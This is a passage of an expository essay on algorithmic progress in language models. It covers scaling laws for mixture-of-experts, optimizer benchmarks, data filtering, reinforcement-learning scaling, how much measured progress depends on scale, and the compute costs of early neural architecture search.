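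Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, tested how the benefit changes with size. They trained 168 models at six base sizes, with up to 512 experts and three ways of routing. Routing lowered the loss at every size, but it helped larger models less. They described the pattern with an equation that, leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, is

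log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters that each token uses and E the number of experts. The fitted b is negative, so more experts lower the loss. The fitted c is positive, so the benefit weakens as N grows, and it disappears when N reaches 10^(−b/c). Clark and colleagues calculated that this would happen at 937 billion parameters for the best routing method, and at 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two.

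The forecast is very sensitive to small errors in two fitted numbers, because their ratio appears in an exponent. For the best method, the rounded values are b = −0.108 and c = 0.009, so the benefit would end at about 1,000 billion parameters. If c were 0.010, it would end at 63 billion.

The experiment's design also limits the forecast. All the models trained on 130 billion tokens, so the larger ones had much less text per parameter. Developers with more compute normally increase both model size and training data. Clark and colleagues warned that the cutoff depended heavily on the number of tokens and expected more tokens to raise it.

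Later work found the opposite trend. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a law in which the advantage over dense models grows with the compute budget. For a model that activates 3.1 percent of its parameters at a time, the law predicts a gain of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP. It was fitted to configurations with gains below 6x and also predicted the held-out configurations with larger gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study, of models with many small experts, that puts the gain at 20x for only 10²⁰ FLOP and also finds that it grows with compute.

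The size of the advantage is much less clear than its direction. At the same 10²⁰ FLOP, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example of a 40 percent saving, a gain of about 1.7. That study did not divide its experts into smaller ones, which may explain part of the difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a constant gain of 2, based on a literature review. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers a theoretical objection to a growing gain. It derives the same exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense ones if N counts only active parameters. Adding experts would then mostly change the constants in the scaling law, so the gain would stay about the same at every scale.

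On balance, the fitted laws suggest that the advantage is more likely to grow than to shrink. They do not test the 937-billion cutoff directly, but they contradict the trend used to derive it.

### Optimizers: a shrinking advantage, or poor tuning?

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, scales the change to each weight separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon, Soap and Shampoo treat the weights of a layer as a matrix and adjust them together. Several papers report that new optimizers train models up to twice as fast as AdamW.

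Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that poorly tuned baselines explained much of this. They found that changing only the learning rate in one widely copied AdamW recipe made training twice as fast. They then compared eleven optimizers on models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. On the smaller models, they varied each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped, and they extrapolated the best settings to the largest model. No optimizer trained models more than 1.4× as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones fell to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. From their fitted curves, they predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

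Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disagree. Across almost the same range of sizes, 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they found a steady advantage of about 1.4× for Muon, Soap and Shampoo. To get it, they had to correctly adjust the learning rate and the weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero) as the model grew. When they kept both constant, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW, its advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1×.

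Such small errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40 percent in estimated compute, which is as large as the whole advantage they measured. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. If the extrapolation worked less well for Muon, Muon's advantage would have seemed to shrink even if it had not.

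Two studies from 2026 also cast doubt on the decline. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) finds nearly identical exponents for AdamW and Muon, so Muon's gain is about the same throughout the tested range, at 1.55 (1.49 to 1.63). *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a change to how Muon applies weight decay. At small scale, tuning the baseline with equal care removed about 90 percent of the reported improvement. But the remainder grew from about 10 percent to 21 percent of the original gap as the number of active parameters rose eightfold.

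The evidence of a shrinking advantage is better for optimizers that use only the sign of each update. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that they can beat AdamW on small models if each training step uses enough text, but they lose this lead on larger ones. For Muon and similar optimizers, the evidence fits a modest, roughly constant gain better than a shrinking one.

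These comparisons also show that total compute may not determine the gain. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of matrix-based optimizers fell with model size but rose with the amount of text per parameter. Two runs with equal compute can therefore gain different amounts from the same optimizer if one uses a larger model and the other more text. f(C) is well defined only if researchers specify how they divide compute between model size and text.

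The gain also depends on whether the comparison counts the optimizer's own operations. Qiu and colleagues left them out, reasoning that a good implementation adds little to the running time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) timed a reference implementation on small models, where the Muon step took over half of the training time. Muon won every comparison at equal data, but AdamW won on language models at equal training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested larger models, with 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its advantage per training step at all four sizes and eventually reached a lower loss, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time.

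### Data filtering: help that turns into a handicap

Developers usually train on a small, selected part of the text available on the web. At ordinary scales this saves a lot of compute. One heavily filtered collection, DCLM-Baseline, reportedly needs a tenth as much as older collections. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filtering would still help a developer with almost unlimited compute.

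They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because they could not train on all 240 trillion tokens in the version they used. To this sample they applied five standard filters, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They then trained models of increasing size for longer and longer on the unfiltered sample and each filtered version. Shrinking the filtered and unfiltered collections together let them imitate, with little compute, a future in which developers have more compute than text to use it on.

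With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on four of the five filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five, if they were trained long enough. Models trained on a small filtered collection go through the same text many times and eventually stop improving. At that point the gain function has no finite value, because no amount of extra compute on the filtered text would match the unfiltered result.

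Mohri and colleagues suggest that large models have enough capacity to keep bad text from interfering with what they learn from good text. They tested this by adding documents with the words in random order to the training data. The additions hurt the smallest model, but most of them improved a model with 330 million parameters, probably because a scrambled document still shows which words occur together.

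To estimate the crossover for the full archive, they repeated the comparison with larger samples and one of the filters, RefinedWeb. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to beat the model trained on filtered text, about three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens, and about ten through one of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Two extrapolations from these results both put the crossover for the full archive near 10³⁰ FLOP.

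That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest run for which Mohri and colleagues had an estimate. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the increase would take nearly five years. The projection also extrapolates far beyond their data, since the full archive is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample they tested. They trained only dense models, without post-training, and note that synthetic text could raise the crossover point by giving developers more good data. For now, filtering remains worthwhile, and nobody yet has enough compute to do without it at full scale.

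### Rankings that reverse in reinforcement learning

Crossovers also occur in the later training that teaches models to reason. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Performance is a pass rate, which cannot exceed 1, so it eventually has to level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe it with an S-shaped curve:

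R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Two made-up methods show how a ranking can reverse. Both start at 0.20 and have B = 1. The quick method has a ceiling of 0.50 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow method has a ceiling of 0.60 and a C_mid of 3,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the quick method leads by 0.35 to 0.30. The curves cross at 5,000 GPU-hours. After 9,000 GPU-hours, the slow method reaches 0.50, which the quick method can approach but never reach.

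Khatri and colleagues found that some training choices slowed a model's early progress but raised the ceiling its performance approached as compute grew. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, up from 14,000, had this effect, as did using larger batches of problems. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the variation of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Several other popular choices, such as how to normalise rewards, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

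The effect of one choice can depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options, then tested the recipe with each one removed in turn. Most of the reduced recipes reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in how fast they approached them. Even the more precise arithmetic made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model at that stage, although it still helped a larger one. Testing a change in an otherwise weak recipe can therefore overstate the change's long-run value.

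A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted its performance at 100,000. Predictions were less reliable for less stable recipes.

### Sorting techniques into two classes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to sort the main advances in language models by whether their benefits depend on scale. They classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention (which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones) as scale-dependent. The scale-invariant advances include layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order.

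Estimates based on published results put the gains at 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, about 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention and about 7-fold for mixture-of-experts models. These estimates cannot show whether the gains depend on scale, because each comes from comparisons over a narrow range of compute. Some are also based on training time, which depends on the hardware as well as the number of operations.

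Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models at two sizes. The techniques they had classed as scale-invariant gave a combined gain of up to 3.5x. The scale-dependent ones made the smaller models perform worse than the baseline and the larger ones about the same. They had predicted this trend, but the scale-dependent techniques showed no benefit at either size. Two sizes are also too few to show whether the gain will keep growing or level off at 1x, the baseline.

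Their reasons for calling mixture-of-experts models scale-dependent also combine two questions. One reason is that the gain seems largest in very large models. Another is that such models need a lot of memory and fast connections between chips, because all the experts have to be stored even if each token uses only a few. The memory requirement limits who can use the technique, but it doesn't show how f(C) changes with training compute.

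### What a small experiment can and cannot reveal

An experiment at one scale gives one point on the gain function. That is enough if the technique is scale-invariant, but researchers cannot tell from one point whether it is. In the worked example above, a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP would show the new method needing 2.5 times as much compute as the old one. A sensible researcher would abandon it, even though it would need 90 percent less compute than the old one at 10²⁵ FLOP.

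Tests at several scales can reveal the trend, but extrapolation magnifies small errors. Suppose researchers measure the gain in that example correctly at 10¹⁹ FLOP but estimate β as 0.095 or 0.105 when it is really 0.10. They would then forecast a gain of 5.6 or 17 at 10²⁵ FLOP, when the true gain is 10. Poor tuning at one of the tested scales could easily cause this 5 percent error in β.

Small experiments are most informative when they preserve the conditions that will matter at large scale. Mohri and colleagues did this by shrinking the supply of text along with the model. Clark and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed, and their forecast pointed in the wrong direction. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in a run, as the learning rate falls, so they advise comparing only finished runs. The most convincing check is to make a forecast and then do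 the larger run, as Khatri and colleagues did. But their checks extended only two or three times beyond the fitted range, and a developer choosing a method for a frontier model may have to extrapolate a thousandfold.

Large budgets therefore help researchers find scale-dependent techniques as well as use them. Forethought argues that such techniques are easier to notice in larger experiments, because a large enough gain will show up even in a clumsy implementation. A group limited to small runs might test the same idea and find that it hurts performance. But once someone publishes the result, that group knows the method is worth trying again when its own budget passes the crossover.

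## How much measured progress came from scaling up

A technique whose advantage grows with compute looks like steady algorithmic progress while compute is increasing. Some of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attributed to better algorithms could therefore be a result of using more compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is the main attempt to find out how much of the measured progress came from scaling up. They removed newer ideas from small models to see how much each one helped, measured how the largest gain changed with compute, and extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. The November 2026 version accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from two changes whose value depends on scale.

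### Small models, small gains

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on small Transformers, removing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute each weakened model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the Adam optimizer, rotary embeddings, the type and position of the normalisation layers, the learning rate schedule, and SwiGLU, a newer formula for how strongly each unit responds to its input.

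A few components, such as Adam, roughly halved the compute needed, but most saved much less. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold saving, but when Gundlach and colleagues removed all the components at once, the model needed only 7.9 times as much compute. One likely reason is that the older components work well together, so an old component does more harm in a modern model than in an old one. Multiplying gains from separate papers will probably overestimate the total.

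For improvements they did not test, they took rough values from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Together, these multiply to just under 10×. The tested and untested improvements combined account for less than a 100-fold gain, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

### The Transformer's growing lead

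Before the Transformer arrived in 2017, the best language models were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can compare each token directly with the earlier ones.

Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs on web text: an LSTM with settings from the 2017 literature, a "Modern Transformer" with all the improvements they had tested, and a "Retro Transformer" that replaced four of the Modern Transformer's components with older ones. They trained each design at eight sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 11 million for the LSTM, and tuned the learning rate with equal effort for all three. They then took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted 1.9, which they assumed no model could get below, and fitted a power law to the remainder.

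The curves for the two Transformers were nearly parallel, so the improvements since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute throughout the tested range. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly as compute increased. In an earlier version of the paper, the Modern Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The paper uses Epoch AI's trend for notable models to put the 2023 compute frontier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Its current version extrapolates to that budget and estimates a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an older-style Transformer, even one that divides its compute badly between model size and data.

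Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, using an equation that keeps the gain the same at every scale. If the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of training runs, they could have counted that growth as general progress over time.

### A scaling rule that got worse with scale

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for putting most of any extra compute into model size. Under this rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase both by about the same factor. Their rule is named Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it.

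Here Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain instead of running an experiment. They assumed that the loss follows the equation behind the Chinchilla rule,

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For any budget, they could then work out the loss under Kaplan's rule and ask how much compute the best division would need to match it.

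Under Kaplan's rule, a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have about 50 billion parameters and use 43 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.22. The best division of the same compute is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, which would lower the predicted loss to 2.12. A model with the best division for its compute could reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is 3.7.

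Their formula gives these gains at other budgets:

| Training compute under Kaplan's rule | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 |

The two rules nearly agree around 10¹⁹ FLOP, within the range Kaplan and colleagues tested. Later researchers traced their error to using small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and keeping the warm-up period the same length in every run. The error made little difference at first, and finding it required many large training runs, which may be why the correction took two years.

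Ho and colleagues estimated that the Chinchilla rule was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of average progress. At the rate of progress they measured, that is roughly a 2- to 4-fold gain, so the two studies agree much more closely on the Chinchilla rule than on the Transformer.

### Adding up the gains

The third factor in the total is 2.6, for all the scale-invariant improvements together, including the 2× from mixture-of-experts models. The full calculation for 2023 is

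352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360,

with a small difference due to rounding. On a logarithmic scale, the change from LSTMs to Transformers supplies about 72 percent of the total, the Chinchilla rule 16 percent and everything else 12 percent.

A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1× a year, compared with the 2.7× that Ho and colleagues estimated. It is smaller than a 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. Better datasets and tokenizers, which the calculation leaves out, could explain most of that difference if the rough estimates of their effects, 3× and 1.6×, are right.

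At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from algorithms is only about 20-fold. Moore's law gives 32-fold in a decade, so someone with a very small budget would have gained more from hardware than from algorithms. At the 2023 frontier, compute is 1.3 million times larger than 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the gain from algorithms is about 170 times larger than it is at that scale.

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the calculation makes it look. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930 for the same period, as does its abstract for the 2026 ICML conference. A projection to 2025 gave 21,400. The factors of 3.7 and 2.6 have not changed, so the whole difference for 2023 comes from the Transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM, which was revised from 725 to 352.

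A very small change in the fitted curves can do this. The previous section's formula makes the gain proportional to C^(1 − α/β), where α is the older method's exponent and β the newer one's. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude below the 2023 frontier. Over that range, changing the exponent of C by 0.06 doubles or halves the result. If β is about 0.1, an error of 0.006 in α changes the exponent by that much. α and β also depend on the assumed floor on the loss, and estimates of that floor in other studies range from 1.68 to 2.01.

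Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485 to 35,860 under one set of assumptions and from 17 to 2.16 million under another. Both ranges include 22,000, but they are so wide that a total within a factor of 6.5 of it only weakly supports the explanation.

The share of progress that depends on scale is less uncertain than the total. If the total gain were 485-fold and the scale-invariant part were still 2.6-fold, the two scale-dependent changes would supply about 85 percent of the logarithmic gain. If the total were 17-fold, the lowest figure in the analysis, they would supply about two thirds.

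### Progress compared with what?

Scale-dependent techniques also make the measured rate of progress depend on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with the frontier compute of its year. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute budgets increase, while their gain over dense Transformers stays at 2.

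Both rates correctly describe the same models, although the zero assumes that mixture-of-experts models save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which recent evidence makes doubtful. A developer who already uses dense Transformers can learn what to expect only from the second comparison. A forecaster could correctly predict decades of progress relative to LSTMs even if today's best methods stayed the same throughout.

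Forethought got around this problem by holding compute fixed, using figures from the earlier version. Following the frontier from 2017 to 2025 gives the 21,400-fold gain, a doubling about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain over the same years is 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain still comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so the fixed-compute rate would be far lower for a period that began after the switch.

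### Doubts about the LSTM comparison

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between LSTMs and Transformers grows as models get larger, but they tested only small models. The gap might grow more slowly in larger ones, or stop growing. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls extrapolating to larger models heroic, but thinks the result lends "quite a bit of weight" to the idea that much of the measured progress depends on scale.

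The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because many people have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They used a single layer at every size because that had worked best for a network with 10 million parameters and beat two layers at the smallest and largest sizes they tested. Nobody knows whether one layer would still be best in a network a thousand times larger.

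If poor tuning wasted the same proportion of the LSTM's compute at every size, the Transformer's measured lead would be too large but would grow at the right rate. If tuning got worse with size, the exponent would be wrong too, as seems to have happened in some comparisons of Muon with AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might change the scaling relationship itself. They cite SGD, a simpler optimizer that researchers long thought inherently worse than Adam for Transformers. In 2025, Srećković and colleagues found only a small difference between the two with the right settings.

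The experiment may also have favoured the LSTM by limiting all the models to passages of 128 tokens, which is not much for an LSTM to remember. The Transformer's advantage could be greater on the much longer passages that modern models process.

It is also unclear whether Ho and colleagues' method would mistake scaling for progress. Their data include models trained with similar compute in different years. If the later models were no better, a good fit should find no algorithmic progress after the switch to Transformers, however fast budgets grew. A reader made this objection in the discussion below AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues' results. The reader added that time and compute rise together so closely in the data that the fit can hardly separate their effects. The mistake is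 therefore possible, but this does not show that it happened.

The paper explains progress in pre-training up to 2023, leaving out reinforcement learning, training on instructions, and the shift to models that reason at length. It also measures efficiency in FLOP, so it doesn't count improvements that keep a large run from failing or let chips work faster. Gundlach and colleagues note that several components they tested barely saved compute but made training more stable. At the frontier, a developer may be unable to do a larger run without such a component.

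### The case for better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, instead attributes recent progress largely to changes in training data. Millidge argues that language model designs changed little between 2022 and 2024, while training data changed enormously. Developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, material written by paid experts, and synthetic data (text generated by other models) aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure.

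Millidge's main example compares two models with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to the data, and guesses that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008. The example is suggestive, but Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, so part of the improvement came from additional training compute.

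Developers' spending also suggests that they value data highly. Millidge put the annual revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each in 2025, most of it probably from large AI developers. Ho says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. This spending is evidence that better data improves the models, but we can't tell from it how much compute the data saves.

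This explanation may be compatible with the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, which leaves little progress for data to explain, because the two concern different measurements. Ho and colleagues estimated progress from loss, partly on text from Wikipedia. Training on mathematics problems can greatly raise a model's score on a mathematics exam while barely improving its predictions of Wikipedia text. Several readers pointed this out in an online discussion of Millidge's essay, where one of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the paper makes no claim about capabilities in general and that nobody understands well how loss relates to performance on tasks. Scaling could therefore explain most of the progress in loss while data explained most of the progress on benchmarks.

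Millidge proposed training an old and a new model design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether the new design or the new data helps more. Millidge expected the data to help more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

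At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7. As in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, the gains did not multiply. Changing both from their 2019 to their 2025 versions gave a gain of about 1.57× a year, or 15-fold in total, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

The experiment gives good support to Millidge for small models and broad knowledge questions, but it could not have detected either of the two large effects that Gundlach and colleagues reported. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so it could not measure the gain from adopting that architecture. Patel and Han also looked for the best division of compute between model size and data for every combination, which removes the error in Kaplan's rule. They compared the effect of data with that of the smaller improvements to the Transformer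 since 2019. Their gain of 3.7 for those improvements is close to the 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to scale-invariant changes, though the lists of improvements differ.

The small scale of the experiment probably favours data improvements over recipe changes. Small models have little capacity to waste, so careful data selection helps them most, and Mohri and colleagues found that filtering can hurt models trained with enough compute. Some of the recipe changes are also meant to keep much larger models stable. However, the experiment may understate the role of data in another way, because Patel and Han used neither synthetic data nor material from paid experts, and these may have contributed a lot to recent frontier models. The results also depend on their choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 dataset with a lot of code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than an older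 collection of ordinary web pages, perhaps because the benchmarks covered little of what it contained.

### Progress in 2025 without much more compute

In February 2026, Ho pointed out that capabilities had risen over the previous year even though training compute had not grown much. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with far less compute. If progress had come only from the advantage of scale-dependent techniques, it should have nearly stopped when training runs stopped growing.

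Ho thinks that better data explains the observation more easily. The observation makes it hard to extend Gundlach and colleagues' result to recent capabilities, but it is less relevant to their estimate for loss up to 2023. Changes other than better data could also explain it. Developers had learned to train models to reason, and models could spend more compute on each answer, which does not count as training compute. Reinforcement learning may also need a minimum scale to work. A developer could move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning and benefit from scale there, even if total training compute stayed about the same.

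Ho is not convinced that data explains all of the progress either. Some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still found very fast progress. Ho estimates a gain of 10× a year for all training, which would imply a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Neither better data nor growing returns to scale clearly explains a gain that large, and Ho suspects that both contributed.

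### What is left for ordinary algorithmic improvements

Setting aside the Transformer, the Chinchilla rule and better data, Byrnes estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have together probably raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. Byrnes allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the other changes taken from Gundlach and colleagues, and 2× for newer ideas that they did not cover.

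Byrnes puts engineering for particular chips in a separate category, because its gains have a ceiling. Suppose a developer uses 60 percent of its chips' top speed, then buys more chips, and the figure drops to 40 percent because of communication delays. Engineers who restore it to 60 percent make training 1.5 times as fast. But the developer's compute count already includes the new chips, so treating this speedup as algorithmic progress would count part of the growth twice. One critic's figures fit this description. They show that large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' top speed, with no strong trend.

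The same critic argued that Byrnes relied too much on Gundlach and colleagues, who had tested only about six of the field's more than 40 innovations. In response to such comments, Byrnes raised the estimate from 3–5 to the present limit of 10. One of the paper's authors replied that many of the missing innovations fell outside the period it covers, which ends in the first half of 2023. Another reader thought that tests on such small models could miss large gains, and Byrnes agreed that inaccuracies were likely.

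The critic also argued that a hidden algorithmic gain could be large. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 matched two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, and no published algorithm obviously explained the difference. Byrnes replied that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Neither the hidden gain nor the book data has been tested as an explanation. Whatever the cause, the older model was more efficient, so differences between developers can be larger than two years of progress.

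As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's performance. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the drop could come from cheaper hardware (6×), learning algorithms (5×), engineering (2.5×) and better data (8×). These four guesses multiply to 600, but other combinations would too. The hardware figure assumes improvement of 30 percent a year. At the 49 percent that Epoch AI now reports, hardware would account for 16×, leaving less for the other factors, although nanochat did not run on the newest chips.

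A more controlled measurement comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss in the least time. Everyone uses the same data and nearly the same model size, so the gains can't come from better data or scaling. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithms in the contest improve by about 1.6× (60 percent) a year, faster than Byrnes's 30 percent or the 24 percent a year that Patel and Han found for model recipes. But contestants work on one small target and publish every record, so they may find savings that would not carry over to other models.

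| Source | What is held fixed | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Nothing: compute follows the frontier | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Forethought, from the paper's earlier version | Compute, at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2017–2025, including the switch to Transformers | 1.9× |
| Patel and Han, new data only | Compute and model recipe | 2019–2025 | 1.51× |
| Patel and Han, new recipes only | Compute and data | 2019–2025 | 1.24× |
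| Byrnes | Data; excludes the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule | 2018–2026 | about 1.3× |
| Gundlach, NanoGPT speedrun | Data and model size | since 2024 | 1.6× |

The line between data and algorithms is partly a matter of definition. One of Byrnes's readers argued that synthetic data should count as an algorithmic improvement, because better algorithms produce it. The Go program AlphaGo Zero generated all its training games by playing against itself, and few people would credit its success to data collection. Reinforcement learning on written problems is harder to classify, because the method requires those problems, but they were of little use before someone invented it.

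## Neural architecture search: what became of an expensive method

The hardware needed for neural architecture search fell from hundreds of GPUs to one in little more than a year, almost entirely because of better algorithms. But the searches that used less compute were less reliable, and researchers disagreed about how much the search itself contributed to the results.

### How the first search worked

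Zoph and Le relied on the fact that a list of choices can fully describe a network. A small network called the controller writes the list one item at a time. For each layer of an image classifier, it chooses the size and number of the filters that scan the image, and which earlier layers feed into this one. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The controller proposes a design.
2. A GPU trains a network with that design from random weights, for 50 passes through 45,000 small photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10.
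3. The trained network labels 5,000 photographs it has not seen. Its accuracy, cubed, is the reward.
4. The controller changes its own weights to make designs with above-average rewards more likely.

The last step follows a standard rule from reinforcement learning:

change in θ ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log P(design; θ).

Here θ is the controller's weights, R is the reward, b is a running average of earlier results, and P is the probability that the controller proposes the design. The update makes that design's choices more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below b. Cubing the accuracy exaggerates differences between good designs. For example, 90 and 92 percent become 0.729 and 0.779.

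A hundred copies of the controller each tried eight designs at a time, using 800 GPUs in total. The first networks had six layers, and the controller added two more after every 1,600 designs. After 12,800 designs, Zoph and Le took the best one, tuned its training settings and trained it for longer. The resulting network roughly matched those designed by human experts but did not clearly beat them. With some extra filters, it mislabelled 3.65 percent of the test photographs, compared with 3.74 percent for a comparable network designed by people and 3.46 percent for a newer, more parameter-efficient version of that network.

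Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, report that Zoph and Le's earlier search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days (misprinted as "GPU-hours"). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* gives two weeks, which would halve the total. The longer figure is probably right, since Zoph and Le also worked on the 2017 paper.

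The search took 22,400 GPU-days for 12,800 candidate designs, an average of 42 GPU-hours each. The controller had only 35 units in each of its two layers, so nearly all the computation went into training the candidates. The search used only each candidate's accuracy and discarded its weights, so the next candidate had to relearn much the same things about photographs.

### Where the savings came from

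Zoph and colleagues made the candidates smaller. They searched for a building block, called a cell, and stacked copies of it in a fixed arrangement. During the search they trained small networks briefly, then built a larger network from the best cell. The search took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, for about 20,000 candidates. Each candidate took about 2.4 GPU-hours, down from 42.

A cell found on CIFAR-10 also worked on ImageNet, where a direct search would have needed far more computation. The largest of the resulting networks, called NASNets, labelled 82.7 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. It matched the accuracy of SENet, the best hand-designed network at the time, while using 44 percent fewer operations per image.

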